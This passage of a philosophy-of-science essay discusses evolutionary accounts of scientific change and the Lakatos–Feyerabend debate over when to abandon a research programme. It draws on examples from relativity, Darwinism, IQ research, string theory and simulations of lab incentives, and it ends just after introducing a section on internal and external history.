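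Critics object that scientific variation is often guided. Le Verrier, for example, calculated where Neptune should be instead of trying positions at random. Campbell answered that the knowledge guiding a search itself comes from earlier trials, which were blind when people made them. Le Verrier relied on Newton's laws, which had by then survived a century and a half of testing. This answer is reasonable, but it moves the blind trials back to a stage that historians can rarely observe and adds little to our understanding of how Le Verrier found the planet. The comparison with evolution seems more useful for explaining what happens to an assumption after someone proposes it.

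Campbell also suggested that scientists trust about 95 per cent of what they rely on while they doubt the part they are testing. The figure is not a measurement. His idea differs from Lakatos's in that the doubted part moves from one test to the next, so scientists can eventually question any assumption, though never all of them at once.

### Hull's lineages

The American philosopher of biology David Hull (1935–2010) gave the most detailed account of this kind in *Science as a Process* (1988). He first described natural selection in terms that also apply beyond living things. A replicator is anything that passes on its structure through copies, as a gene does. An interactor is anything that, like an organism, interacts with its surroundings as a unit in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A lineage is a line of descent that changes over time as a result.

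Abrantes and El-Hani, in *Gould, Hull, and the Individuation of Scientific Theories*, set out a comparison between science and biological evolution. The replicators in science are ideas, including solutions to problems, methods and beliefs about the goals of research. A theory corresponds to an organism's genes, the consequences that scientists derive from it correspond to the organism's body and behaviour, and observations correspond to the environment. Scientists derive only a few of a theory's possible consequences, so whether the whole theory survives depends on a small part of it. Hull concluded, as Duhem had, that no single experiment is decisive.

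Hull found it harder to say what the interactors are. He first said they are scientists, but had withdrawn this by 2001 because ideas do not produce the scientists who hold them in the way that genes help to produce organisms. Abrantes and El-Hani are reluctant to drop scientists from the role altogether, because a theory cannot test itself. They also report a common complaint that Hull says nothing about how individual scientists think.

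Hull's account of what selects ideas is more convincing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, he thought that scientists want others to accept and use their ideas, and want credit for them. Citing earlier work gains support for a new claim by making it appear to rest on established results, but also makes the claim look less original. Citations are both a reward for the people cited and a means of copying their ideas. Few scientists have all the skills they need, so they form research groups whose members use one another's ideas much more than outsiders' ideas.

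Members of a group test their work before they publish it, but they share some assumptions that nobody in the group thinks to question. Rivals outside the group take different things for granted, and they can refute the group's claims without harming their own careers. Hull therefore thought that science could correct its errors even if individual scientists were ambitious and biased. The group's unquestioned assumptions also suggest a less deliberate origin for Lakatos's negative heuristic, since a group may protect its core simply because its members never discuss it.

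Hull defined a lineage by descent. Two scientists have the same concept, in his sense, only if copying connects their uses of it, directly or through a common source. Similar content is neither necessary nor sufficient. Biologists also distinguish descent from similarity when they say that bats and birds did not inherit their wings from a winged common ancestor. On this view, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, would have started two lineages with nearly the same content.

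If a theory's content keeps changing, it is unclear what a name such as "Darwinism" refers to. Hull borrowed a solution from taxonomists, who attach a new species' name to one preserved specimen. The specimen need not be typical, and the name covers everything that belongs to the same species. A historian could likewise choose one version of a theory, such as Darwin's in 1859, and apply the name to everything connected to it by descent.

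### Does Darwinism have a core?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that descent was necessary but not enough. In *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002) he argued that evolutionary theory had changed greatly but was still Darwinian, because it kept a small set of claims without which the whole would collapse. He described this core under three headings:

- **Agency.** This concerns what natural selection acts on. Darwin's answer was individual organisms.
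- **Efficacy.** This concerns what selection can achieve. Darwin held that it creates well-adapted organisms as well as eliminating badly adapted ones.
- **Scope.** This concerns how much selection explains. Darwin thought that the same process, continued for long enough, accounts for the whole history of life.

Gould argued against Hull that descent alone cannot make a doctrine Darwinism. He imagined an unbroken chain of teachers and students leading from Darwin to a group who believe that God created each species separately within six days. Their doctrine would be Darwinism if only descent mattered. Hull accepted that a statement can evolve into its own contradiction. He thought that successful theories have no fixed essence, and that the only research programmes that could have one are "those that fall stillborn from the press or degenerate into ideologies". He rejected Lakatos's hard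 core for a similar reason. He thought that philosophers reconstruct it afterwards and that it does not explain how theories change.

Abrantes and El-Hani defend Hull by comparing Gould's example to the origin of a new species. Each generation's ideas resemble those of its teachers, but small differences can add up over many generations. Lineages separate when two groups stop exchanging ideas, so creationists who split off from other Darwinians would have their own theory, descended from Darwin's. This defence works if there is a split, but Gould's example does not require one. The whole community could change its mind gradually, without any break in communication, and Hull would still have to call the result Darwinism.

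Gould's position also has a difficulty, because he argued that selection can act on species as well as on organisms. If the core includes Darwin's view that the organism is the unit of selection, Gould had given up part of the core. If the core includes only the claim that selection acts on something, it has survived, but mainly because it rules out less.

Which criterion is better depends on its purpose. Hull's is suitable for tracing who influenced whom. Gould's is better for judging evidence, since breeding experiments that support natural selection don't support a doctrine of separate creation, no matter who taught its believers. Gould's picture of the history is closer to Hull's than their dispute suggests. Michel Janssen, a historian of physics, recounts in a chapter of Love and Wimsatt's *Beyond the Meme* (2019) that Gould took this picture from the naturalist Hugh Falconer. In 1863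 Falconer compared Darwin's theory to Milan cathedral, which builders worked on for centuries in conflicting styles. Darwin replied that the whole "framework will stand", not only the foundations. Gould thought Falconer was nearer the truth.

### Generative entrenchment

Even if a lineage can lose any of its assumptions, some of them last a long time. Wimsatt explains this by generative entrenchment, the process by which an element becomes harder to change as more things come to depend on it. The idea comes from the study of embryos and evolution, the subject of Schank and Wimsatt's *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution* (1987). An early change in an embryo's development usually affects more of what follows than a late one, so it is more likely to be fatal.

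Wimsatt's standard example is the genetic code, the system by which cells translate DNA into proteins. Francis Crick called it a "frozen accident". Another code might have worked as well at the start, but a change now would alter many proteins at once. Screw threads became fixed in a similar way. Manufacturers keep to the standard sizes, whether or not they are the best possible, because so many other parts have to fit them.

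Nancy Nersessian, who studied a biomedical engineering laboratory for several years, found the same pattern in research. Her chapter in Love and Wimsatt's edited volume describes a device called the flow loop, which passes fluid over living cells to imitate the force of blood on an artery wall. The laboratory later had to design its living models of blood vessels to work with the flow loop, and most of its experiments came to include the device. The researchers also became used to analysing living tissue with engineers' concepts of mechanical force, so an assumption about how to study cells became entrenched along with the equipment.

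An assumption can quickly become harder to change as more results depend on it. Suppose, for illustration, that each dependent result has a probability of 0.9 of surviving a change to the assumption, independently of the others. If there are two such results, both survive with probability 0.9², or 0.81. If there are forty, all survive with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. Someone trying changes at random would need on average about 1.2 attempts to find one that preserved both results, and about 68 to find one that preserved all forty.

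The numbers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them:

- If scientists will accept a change that loses up to four of the forty results, the probability of an acceptable change rises from 0.015 to about 0.63.
- If the change is so small that each result survives with probability 0.999, all forty survive with probability 0.96.
- If the forty results depend on the assumption in exactly the same way, they survive or fail together, and the probability is 0.9 however many there are.

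Lakatos explained the stability of the core by a methodological decision, which applies equally to everything in the core from the start. Entrenchment comes in degrees and increases with time, without anyone deciding on it. Entrenchment therefore fits general equilibrium theory better, since that core hardened through teaching and use. It may also help to explain why Hall's change to the law of gravitation was so much smaller than Clairaut's, since by Hall's time astronomers had far more calculations that depended on the existing law.

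But an entrenched assumption is not necessarily well supported. Some of what depends on it may be evidence for it, as the discovery of Neptune was for Newton's law. Other dependents, such as textbooks, computer programs and people's training, may make the assumption harder to change without making it more likely to be true. That difficulty is a good reason to try changing something else first. Lakatos wanted to know when scientists are justified in refusing to change the core, and answering that also requires knowing what kinds of things depend on it.

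### Old theories as scaffolds

Wimsatt thought that changes to deeply entrenched elements usually fail but are revolutionary when they succeed. Like Lakatos, he required a new theory to reproduce the old one's main successes, at least approximately. The toy calculation implies that a change meeting this requirement should be very hard to find, yet physicists replaced several of their deepest assumptions between 1905 and 1927.

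To explain how physicists build a new theory, Janssen compares theories to arches. The stones of an arch support one another, so a mason cannot build one by adding stones to an unsupported half-arch. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, writing about the origin of life, pointed out that one can first build a solid wall, stone by stone, and then remove the stones underneath to leave an arch. Janssen suggests that an old theory can serve as the scaffold on which physicists assemble its successor.

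His first example is the space-time of special relativity. In the 1890s Hendrik Lorentz, like most physicists, believed that light travels through a medium called the ether. To explain why experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, he showed that the equations for electric and magnetic fields keep the same form in a moving system if one replaces the positions, times and fields with new quantities. The result was approximate in 1895 and exact in later versions. Lorentz treated the new quantities only as aids to calculation. Einstein recognised that they are what an observer moving with the system would measure, and in 1908 Hermann Minkowski presented the same transformations as the geometry of a four-dimensional space-time. Physicists could then do without the ether, which was less entrenched than it had looked because the results that had seemed to depend on it needed only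 the transformations.

A theorist can build a scaffold for a later theory without intending to. Max Abraham opposed relativity and hoped to reduce all of mechanics to electromagnetism, so he worked out how electromagnetic fields carry energy and momentum. Max Laue rewrote Abraham's equations in Minkowski's four-dimensional form and removed the restriction to electromagnetism. This gave relativity a general mechanics, which Laue presented in his 1911 textbook. In 1912 Einstein called this generalisation relativity's most important new advance and listed Abraham among those responsible for it.

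Einstein used a theory of his own in the same way. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an early version of general relativity with equations for the gravitational field that later proved wrong. Over the next two years, Einstein built a framework around these equations that was modelled on the theory of electromagnetism and ensured that energy and momentum were conserved. In October 1915 he found a mistake in his argument that only the 1913 equations would fit this framework. He kept the framework but replaced its definition of the gravitational field. That gave him almost the right equations, and he added the missing term within the month.

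The framework already specified what any acceptable definition had to satisfy, so Einstein did not have to try definitions at random and hope that conservation of energy would survive. In the toy calculation, this is like raising the probability that each result survives from 0.9 to nearly 1. Scientific variation is not blind, as the objection says, and this helps explain why deep change can happen much faster in science than in the genetic code.

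Lakatos had made a similar point, writing that scientists sometimes graft a new programme on to an older one that contradicts it, as Bohr did with Maxwell's electromagnetism, and that the two compete once the new one is strong enough. Janssen's examples also show which parts the physicists kept. But all five come from relativity and quantum theory, his own specialism, and he expects most cases to be less tidy. For instance, when John von Neumann reformulated quantum mechanics in 1927, he kept some of Pascual Jordan's basic ideas but rebuilt most of the mathematics, and physicists still use a mixture of the old and new versions. In addition, no one can call a theory a scaffold except in hindsight. Einstein believed until October 1915 that his 1913 equations were final, so the comparison with a scaffold could not have led him to replace them.

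### Selection by careers

Hull expected competition for credit to improve science, because rivals would expose one another's mistakes. This depends on how often they check each other's work. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers repeat fewer than 1 per cent of studies in psychology. If publications bring jobs and few people check them, selection may favour whatever produces papers, whether or not it produces true predictions.

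Smaldino and McElreath tested the logic of this worry with a computer simulation of 100 laboratories. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. Its power W is the probability that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its effort e, between 1 and 100, represents how rigorous its methods are. The false-positive rate, which is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, is

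α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e),

so more effort means fewer false positives. But effort also takes time. At each step a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Journals accept every new positive result and no new negative ones.

The table gives what these formulas imply for laboratories with a power of 0.8 that only test new hypotheses.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
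|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 68 | 88% |

After each step of the simulation, one laboratory closes. The simulation then picks ten others at random, and the most successful of these founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes. All the laboratories began with an effort of 75. Over a million steps, average effort fell towards the minimum, and false findings became the majority of those published. This happened because careless laboratories had more descendants, without any laboratory cheating or deliberately lowering its standards.

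Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat published studies, under conditions that should have discouraged carelessness. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still collapsed, although more slowly when half of all studies were replications. Careful laboratories could do better on average, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores and founded most of the new laboratories.

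They also looked for signs of this process in real research, using 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences that covered papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. Power had not improved in half a century, although methodologists had complained about it since 1962. Selection for quick studies could explain this, but so could other factors, such as a shortage of money for larger samples.

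Laboratories' methods evolve in the simulation, but nobody in it holds a theory, and its hypotheses are unrelated to one another. Applying the result to core assumptions therefore requires a further step. An assumption vague enough to yield a publishable result from almost any data would plausibly spread in the same way. Meehl criticized psychology for theories of this kind.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, added something closer to a theory to a model of this kind. Their laboratories could choose between two sets of hypotheses, one more likely to contain true hypotheses than the other. High effort then evolved again, and false positives fell to a minimum, even without replication. This worked better when laboratories had to choose the better set than when they were simply given it. Replication and theory together could do more than either alone.

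Smaldino and McElreath's formulas partly explain this. When one hypothesis in ten is true, a laboratory with an effort of 15 publishes about 2.5 times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, but only about 1.4 times as many when half are true. Better hypotheses reduce the reward for carelessness but do not by themselves remove it. Stewart and Plotkin's result also comes from a model, so it does not establish that real laboratories behave this way. If they do, a positive heuristic that leads scientists to promising hypotheses would make careful work a better way to build a career, a benefit Lakatos did not mention.

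## When to persist and when to give up

Lakatos distinguished progressive from degenerating programmes, but he thought that scientists could usually apply the distinction only in retrospect. His critics asked how it could then help a scientist decide which programme to work on now.

### How rivals compete

Lakatos wanted to know what could give scientists an objective reason to eliminate a programme, that is, to drop its hard core and stop working on it. He thought a rival had to supersede the programme, as wave mechanics superseded Bohr's, and that degeneration alone was not enough. Whenever scientists working on one programme discover a new fact, those working on its rival have to explain it too, and if they can do so only by ad hoc changes, their programme is degenerating by definition.

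Rival programmes seldom address the same problems at first. In Lakatos's example from optics, Newton's programme first modelled refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass or water, while Christiaan Huygens's wave programme first modelled interference, the patterns that overlapping waves produce. As such programmes grow, they begin to cover the same phenomena, until a version of one contradicts a version of the other and an experiment favours one of them. The losing programme can still recover by producing a new version with more content and getting some of it confirmed. Scientists call the experiment crucial only if long efforts at recovery fail. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided the dispute in favour of waves. According to Lakatos, physicists agreed only much later, when Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave programme much further and the Newtonians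 could not match it.

It may also take time to see that a programme has discovered anything. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, seemed for decades to lag behind a rival theory that described heat without mentioning atoms. Kinetic explanations looked like speculative rewordings of familiar facts until 1905, when the theory explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. They then looked like discoveries about atoms. Lakatos therefore wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while, as long as the programme would count as progressive if the rival did not exist.

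### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend thought that this tolerance left Lakatos without a usable standard. His argument, which appeared in the same 1970 volume as Lakatos's main paper, runs roughly as follows:

1. A standard for judging programmes has practical force only if it tells scientists, at some point, to give a programme up.
2. Lakatos's standard either sets a time limit on degeneration or sets none.
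3. If it sets a limit, scientists who obey it will give up some programmes that would have recovered.
4. If it sets none, it never tells anyone to stop, so it forbids nothing.
5. The standard is therefore either harmful or empty.

Lakatos had objected to Popper that giving up a theory at its first failed prediction would destroy good science. Feyerabend replied that a later deadline has the same fault, and asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A fifty-year limit would have ended Prout's programme long before anyone discovered isotopes. Without a limit, Feyerabend thought, Lakatos's standard was only a "verbal ornament". Kuhn similarly demanded criteria that scientists could use at the time.

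The third premise supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Suppose that, of every twenty programmes that go forty years without a confirmed prediction, one later recovers. Dropping all twenty loses that one but frees the people and money tied up in the other nineteen. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how valuable the recovery would have been. Nobody has reliable figures for this, and historians are more likely to write about programmes that recovered than about those that kept failing. Feyerabend showed that any deadline risks ending a programme that would have recovered, but to show that no deadline is worth having, he would also have had to weigh what is lost by waiting.

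### Appraisal and advice

Lakatos answered that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after", but must not deny its poor record. He wrote that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game" as long as the players do not deceive themselves about the risk. He wanted the scores of both sides publicly displayed at all times.

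This reply shows that Feyerabend's fourth premise is false as it stands. A Marxist who explained the 1956 Budapest uprising only after it happened may continue to work on Marxism, but may not present the explanation as a successful prediction. The rule does forbid something, but it concerns honest reporting, which scientists ought to practise whatever they think of research programmes, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether to stay in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a political comparison of Feyerabend's, likening the standard to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them.

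Lakatos wrote that people who stay with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private, because editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. A theorist with a secure salary could live with this, but someone who needs a laboratory would in effect have to stop. Editors and foundations would also have to know when to start refusing, which again raises the problem of setting a time limit. Lakatos admitted that such decisions may be controversial and require common sense. He compared his method to a judge who tells the jury to decide which programmes are progressing but leaves the verdict to them, and he wanted people to be able to appeal.

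Lakatos may not have had a better answer. He and Feyerabend planned a public contest in which Lakatos would reply to Feyerabend's *Against Method*, but Lakatos died in 1974, before the book came out. Feyerabend had been sending him versions of the argument for about six years. According to the encyclopedia entry, Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain many threats to demolish him but no counterargument.

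### Urbach and the Flynn effect

Lakatos's advice to editors and foundations could have done real damage in the dispute between hereditarian and environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores. Urbach's 1974 verdict against the environmental programme had Lakatos's active support. *Lakatos, Reason and History* quotes a passage in which Lakatos included environmentalist theories of intelligence, medieval science and the particle physics of his own day among those that might fail to meet proper scientific standards.

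The evidence that overturned the verdict came from outside psychology. *Flynn, the Age-Table Method, and a metatheory of intelligence* (Matthews and Turkheimer, 2017) describes James Flynn as an American philosopher working alone in Otago, New Zealand. Flynn recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that a Dutch researcher sent him data in November 1984, and that he saw at once that Dutch men had made enormous IQ gains in a single generation. His 1987 paper reported large gains in fourteen nations, and researchers later found them in almost thirty. Scientific American's *Race, IQ and Flynn* gives the rate as three points per decade.

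This mattered because hereditarians thought it implausible that environment alone could create a gap of 15 IQ points between two groups living in the same country. Many of them assumed that genes account for 80 per cent of the variance within a population, which leaves 20 per cent for environmental differences. IQ scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the environmental share corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.2 × 15, or about 6.7 points. To produce a 15-point gap, the groups' average environments would have to differ by 15/6.7, or about 2.2, standard deviations. The average member of one group would then have a better environment than nearly 99 per cent of the other. But at three points per decade, a gap of 15 points opens between people tested fifty years apart, and genes cannot have changed enough to explain it, because the later group consists largely of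 the earlier group's children and grandchildren.

The IQ gains remove a main reason for thinking that environment could not be responsible for differences between groups, though they do not establish why two particular groups differ at a given time. A hereditarian could respond by rejecting the auxiliary hypothesis that the tests measure intelligence. Flynn thought that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are sometimes poor measures of intelligence. But hereditarians need this auxiliary hypothesis to interpret the differences between groups, so rejecting it would undermine much of their own evidence.

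The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper something of an "own goal" for the method. Defenders can reply that Urbach was judging the record up to 1974, and that Lakatos always said a programme's fortunes may change. A later change does not make an assessment of the earlier record wrong.

They cannot also say that the verdict was harmless, since Lakatos wanted funders to act on such verdicts. Flynn did not depend on a large grant for environmental research, but another discoverer might have. They also cannot say that a programme's score has no bearing on its future, because then there would be little reason to keep score. Lakatos accepted that his method needs an inductive principle, which assumes that success in the game of science is some sign of getting closer to the truth. Under that assumption, the 1974 verdict was a forecast, and it turned out badly. One bad forecast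 is a good reason not to cut off a programme's money because of a poor score, though it does not refute a principle that holds only for the most part.

It is also doubtful that the environmental programme recovered as Lakatos described. Flynn recounts that several researchers had already found gains but tended to attribute them to a particular group, nation or kind of test, and that his own inference was partly accidental. This does not sound like researchers using a programme to predict a new fact and then looking for it. The environmental programme benefited when the hereditarian programme acquired a serious anomaly.

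### Acceptance and pursuit

Part of the difficulty is that Lakatos defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it. Laudan separated two decisions that this definition combines, whether to accept a theory and whether to pursue it. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Lecture 14* (2020), accepting a theory in Laudan's sense means treating it as true, while pursuing it means working on it and exploring it. People can reasonably pursue an idea they do not accept.

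Laudan used different criteria for accepting a theory and for pursuing a research tradition. He held that scientists should accept the theories that have solved the most problems, but that it is always rational to pursue the tradition that is currently solving problems fastest. Suppose an established tradition has solved 100 problems and solves 2 more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves 8 more each year. A scientist should accept the established tradition's theories but can rationally pursue the new tradition. If the rates stay the same, the new tradition will catch up after 15 years, when each has solved 130 problems.

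Laudan's rules make Feyerabend's question somewhat less pressing. Scientists do not have to decide when a tradition is finished, because they can compare current rates of progress and change their minds when the rates change. Someone in 1974 could also have worked on environmental explanations of IQ without believing that those explanations were ahead. Godfrey-Smith finds the rules an improvement, and they describe the common and sensible choice to believe the textbook but work on something riskier.

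The rules require someone to count problems, and ten easy ones may matter less than one hard one. A tradition's rate of progress also depends on the period measured. During the decades when the kinetic theory seemed to lag, its rate would have been a poor reason to work on it. Laudan says only that pursuing the fastest tradition is always rational. He leaves open whether pursuing a slower one is irrational, which would mean that everyone should work on the same tradition.

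### Backing the programme that is behind

Lakatos suggested in a footnote that at least some people should stay with an old programme until it has achieved all it can, because the new programme then has to match everything the old one could do. The old programme may also lead to useful auxiliary theories that nobody could have foreseen. He noted that a scientist can work on both programmes, as Newton did when he developed Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets round, to show that it conflicted with Kepler's laws.

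Philip Kitcher gave a more general argument for dividing the work in 1990, and one can illustrate it with a simple model. Ten scientists can each work on one of two programmes, only one of which is on the right track. The leading programme has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one, and the other has 30 per cent. Each scientist in the right programme has a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. If n of them work on the leading programme, the chance that somebody succeeds is

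0.7(1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.6¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

If all ten scientists work on the leading programme, this is about 0.70. If six do and the other four work on its rival, it is about 0.93. The tenth scientist adds almost nothing to the leading programme, but the first few add a good deal to its rival.

Each scientist, however, has a better chance of personally solving the problem in the leading programme (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28) than in the rival (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). If that is all they care about, all ten will choose the leader. They will spread out more if they want credit and have to share it with everyone in the successful programme. With all ten in the leader, each can expect about 0.07 of the credit, while someone who leaves to work alone on the rival can expect 0.12. Two scientists will move before moving no longer benefits anyone, and the community's chance of success rises to 0.88. The example illustrates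 Hull's suggestion that ambition can serve a scientific community fairly well.

The argument does not justify supporting every failing programme. If the second programme had only one chance in a thousand of being right, moving even one scientist to it would reduce the chance of success. The model also assumes that a few people can make progress by themselves, which is false if the work requires a huge instrument.

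This seems to be the best answer to Feyerabend, because a community can gradually reduce its support for a programme and restore it later, without setting a date for everyone to stop. It also counts against Lakatos's advice to research foundations, because refusing all money to the programme that is behind would push the model back towards its worst result. Someone still has to estimate each programme's chances, and Urbach's verdict shows how wrong such estimates can be.

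### When there is no rival

These arguments assume that scientists have at least two programmes to choose from. Ian Hacking and others have taken Lakatos to mean that scientists should not abandon even a bad theory until they have a better one. Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, also read him as preferring work on an unsuccessful programme to giving up. His claim that only a rival provides an objective reason to eliminate a programme supports this reading. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that following this advice would mean subscribing to a theory that has all the signs of being false when one could admit ignorance instead.

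Laudan's distinction also applies here. A scientist can stop believing a theory that keeps failing without having an alternative. Whether to stop working on it depends on what else the scientist could do, including work on other subjects. A chemist who lost faith in Prout's idea could study dyes without first finding another theory of matter. A community that badly wants an answer to a particular question may have better reason to continue than any single member. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme but did not require them to.

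Johansson and Matsubara apply his standard to string theory, which many physicists hope will unite gravity with the other forces of nature. The theory replaces point-like particles with tiny strings, whose different vibrations correspond to different particles. A version that covers all the known kinds of particle requires ten dimensions, so string theorists suppose that six are curled up too small to observe. For a time they hoped to calculate the constants of nature from the theory. Instead they found an immense number of solutions, each with its own constants, and some proposed that a vast number of universes exist with different values.

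Johansson and Matsubara point out that nothing in string theory's hard core suggested many universes. String theorists introduced them after failing to derive values that physicists had long known, and the theory had made no new testable predictions. Johansson and Matsubara conclude that string theory is degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, but they do not recommend abandoning it, because no rival is progressive either. Its main competitor, loop quantum gravity, divides space and time into indivisible units and aims only to give a quantum theory of gravity. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that without empirical tests one cannot really call either programme progressive or degenerating.

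### Stagnant programmes

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, turns this last thought into a third category. In his view, a programme can be judged only if evidence is coming in. If tests are out of reach, the programme is neither progressive nor degenerating but stagnant, and nobody can yet tell whether it is any good. He gives four criteria:

1. Researchers in the field agree that the programme has gone too long without a confirmed prediction to count as progressive.
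2. No rival is making empirical progress. Several programmes can be stagnant together if the same obstacle stops them all.
3. The obstacle lies outside the programme, for example in technology, money or perhaps the limits of human intelligence. It is not a record of wrong predictions or a badly posed problem, and the programme has not simply finished its work.
4. The problem is important enough for people to go on working on it and paying for it.

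Branahl does not set a number of years for the first criterion, because how long it is reasonable to wait differs between fields. He quotes the philosopher Richard Dawid's remark that in fundamental physics the wait for conclusive evidence has grown longer than a scientific career.

His first example is the search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of all the forces between them except gravity. The particle physics that Lakatos had doubted was very successful, and in 2012 physicists found the Higgs boson, the last particle missing from the model. But they have also proposed more than a hundred extensions of the model since the 1970s, and none has been confirmed. Some of these predict particles with energies near 10¹⁵ GeV (a unit of energy). The largest existing accelerator reaches about 10⁴ GeV. A planned successor, which might cost 20 billion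 dollars, could reach 10⁵ GeV in some forty years, and Branahl's very generous estimate for a newer technology is 10⁷ GeV. Direct tests of string theory and loop quantum gravity would need still higher energies, and he counts both as stagnant. But experiments have ruled out many versions of supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for each known particle, and he treats those versions as degenerating.

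"Stagnant" may just be a polite word for "degenerating", and three of the criteria do little to rule that out. The first and fourth depend on the opinions of people who have careers invested in the field. The second may be satisfied because a dominant programme has taken the jobs its rivals would have needed. Branahl also asks whether the thousands of physicists who carry on can all be wrong, which is the kind of appeal to numbers that Lakatos wanted to keep out of the assessment of theories.

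The judgement therefore depends mainly on the third criterion. Branahl says that pseudoscience can never appeal to external limits, but Kuhn's astrologers did so when they blamed their failures on inaccurate birth times and poor planetary tables. In 1600 astrology also had wide support and no successful rival at forecasting people's lives, so it came close to meeting all four criteria. It would help to make the third criterion stricter by requiring a programme's proponents to state beforehand what observation would count against it and what instrument could make that observation. A theory that has always placed its particle at 10¹⁵ GeV meets this condition, unlike one that predicted a particle at 10³ GeV, then at 10⁴ when nothing appeared, and now at 10⁵.

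By this test, string theory has a mixed record. No accelerator can reach the energies at which strings could be detected, and that is not the theorists' fault. But they have also not derived the constants of nature, which they could have done without an accelerator because the values were already known. Leonard Susskind, one of the theory's leading defenders, argues that physicists should be patient because many theories that once seemed untestable later passed tests. These examples leave out the theories that nobody ever managed to test, so they make patience look safer than it is.

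Intelligence researchers, by contrast, spent a century improving their tests without learning much about intelligence, Akbay argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*. The field had few real rivals. Akbay notes that Branahl would call such a programme "stagnant", but Akbay prefers "degenerate". "Degenerate" seems right even by Branahl's criteria, because researchers had test results from millions of people and faced no external barrier.

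Even where the label fits, it gives little guidance about how long to continue. Branahl concedes that on exact time limits, "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins". He thinks the diagnosis should encourage physicists to keep working, but also suggests that governments might "watch and wait" for signs of movement before they pay for the next big accelerator. If movement stopped for lack of a suitable instrument, waiting for movement before building one could mean waiting for ever. For particles near 10¹⁵ GeV, waiting is still sensible, since the planned accelerator would cover only one of the eleven missing powers of ten.

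## Testing the account against the history of science

Lakatos, Feyerabend and Branahl all supported their advice to scientists with episodes from the history of science. Almost any view of science has a few episodes in its favour, and Urbach's verdict on IQ research counts against Lakatos. As a more general test, Lakatos argued that philosophers should compare theories of scientific rationality by how much of the best past science each one counts as rational.

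### Lakatos's test

Lakatos (1970), in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, treated the history of science as evidence about method, much as observations are evidence about nature. The evidence consists of judgements that leading scientists share about particular cases, such as the judgement that Newton's theory was a great achievement. Scientists have rarely agreed on a general definition of good science, but he thought they had agreed on many such cases for two centuries.

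In the first version of the test, a philosopher rejects any theory of rationality that contradicts one of these judgements. Popper's theory fails because, by its standards, astronomers acted irrationally when they kept Newton's laws after learning that Mercury's orbit did not fit them. Inductivism, the view that scientists derive their laws from facts, also fails. Its supporters took André-Marie Ampère's work on electric currents as a model, but Ampère admitted at the end of his book that he had never performed some of the experiments. Lakatos conceded that his own theory fails too. It implies that no experiment defeats a theory immediately, yet physicists quickly gave up the principle of parity (roughly, that nature does not distinguish left from right) when experiments contradicted it in 1957.

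If every theory fails, the test cannot choose between them, so Lakatos made it comparative. In the second version, one theory of rationality improves on another if it shows more of the accepted judgements to be reasonable and also leads to surprising new ones. Popper's theory improved on inductivism because it allowed historians to count a refuted theory as science. For example, inductivists had dismissed as mere error the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Lakatos claimed that his own theory was a further improvement because it shows why the Newtonians' patience and Bohr's work on inconsistent foundations were reasonable. He also predicted that wherever a single experiment is said to have overthrown a theory, historians will find a long contest between two programmes that began before the experiment and continued after it.

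Predictions of this kind can fail. In 1963 Joseph Agassi, a follower of Popper, predicted that important experimental discoveries would turn out to have refuted some theory of the time. He offered five examples, including Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays. Lakatos replied that Agassi had got the history of all five wrong.

It is less clear why scientists' judgements should bind a philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, historically minded philosophers in the 1960s gave their colleagues a choice between calling most past science irrational and accepting that it was generally rational and revising their idea of rationality to fit. Kuhn took the second option as a matter of principle, and Lakatos took it with a reservation. He compared scientists' verdicts to case law and philosophers' rules to statute law, and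 thought the rules should carry more weight when a field has started to degenerate. This is sensible in principle, since a whole field can go wrong, but it also allows a philosopher to discount inconvenient verdicts by declaring the field degenerate. Lakatos suspected particle physics of degenerating shortly before some of its greatest successes.

### Internal and external history

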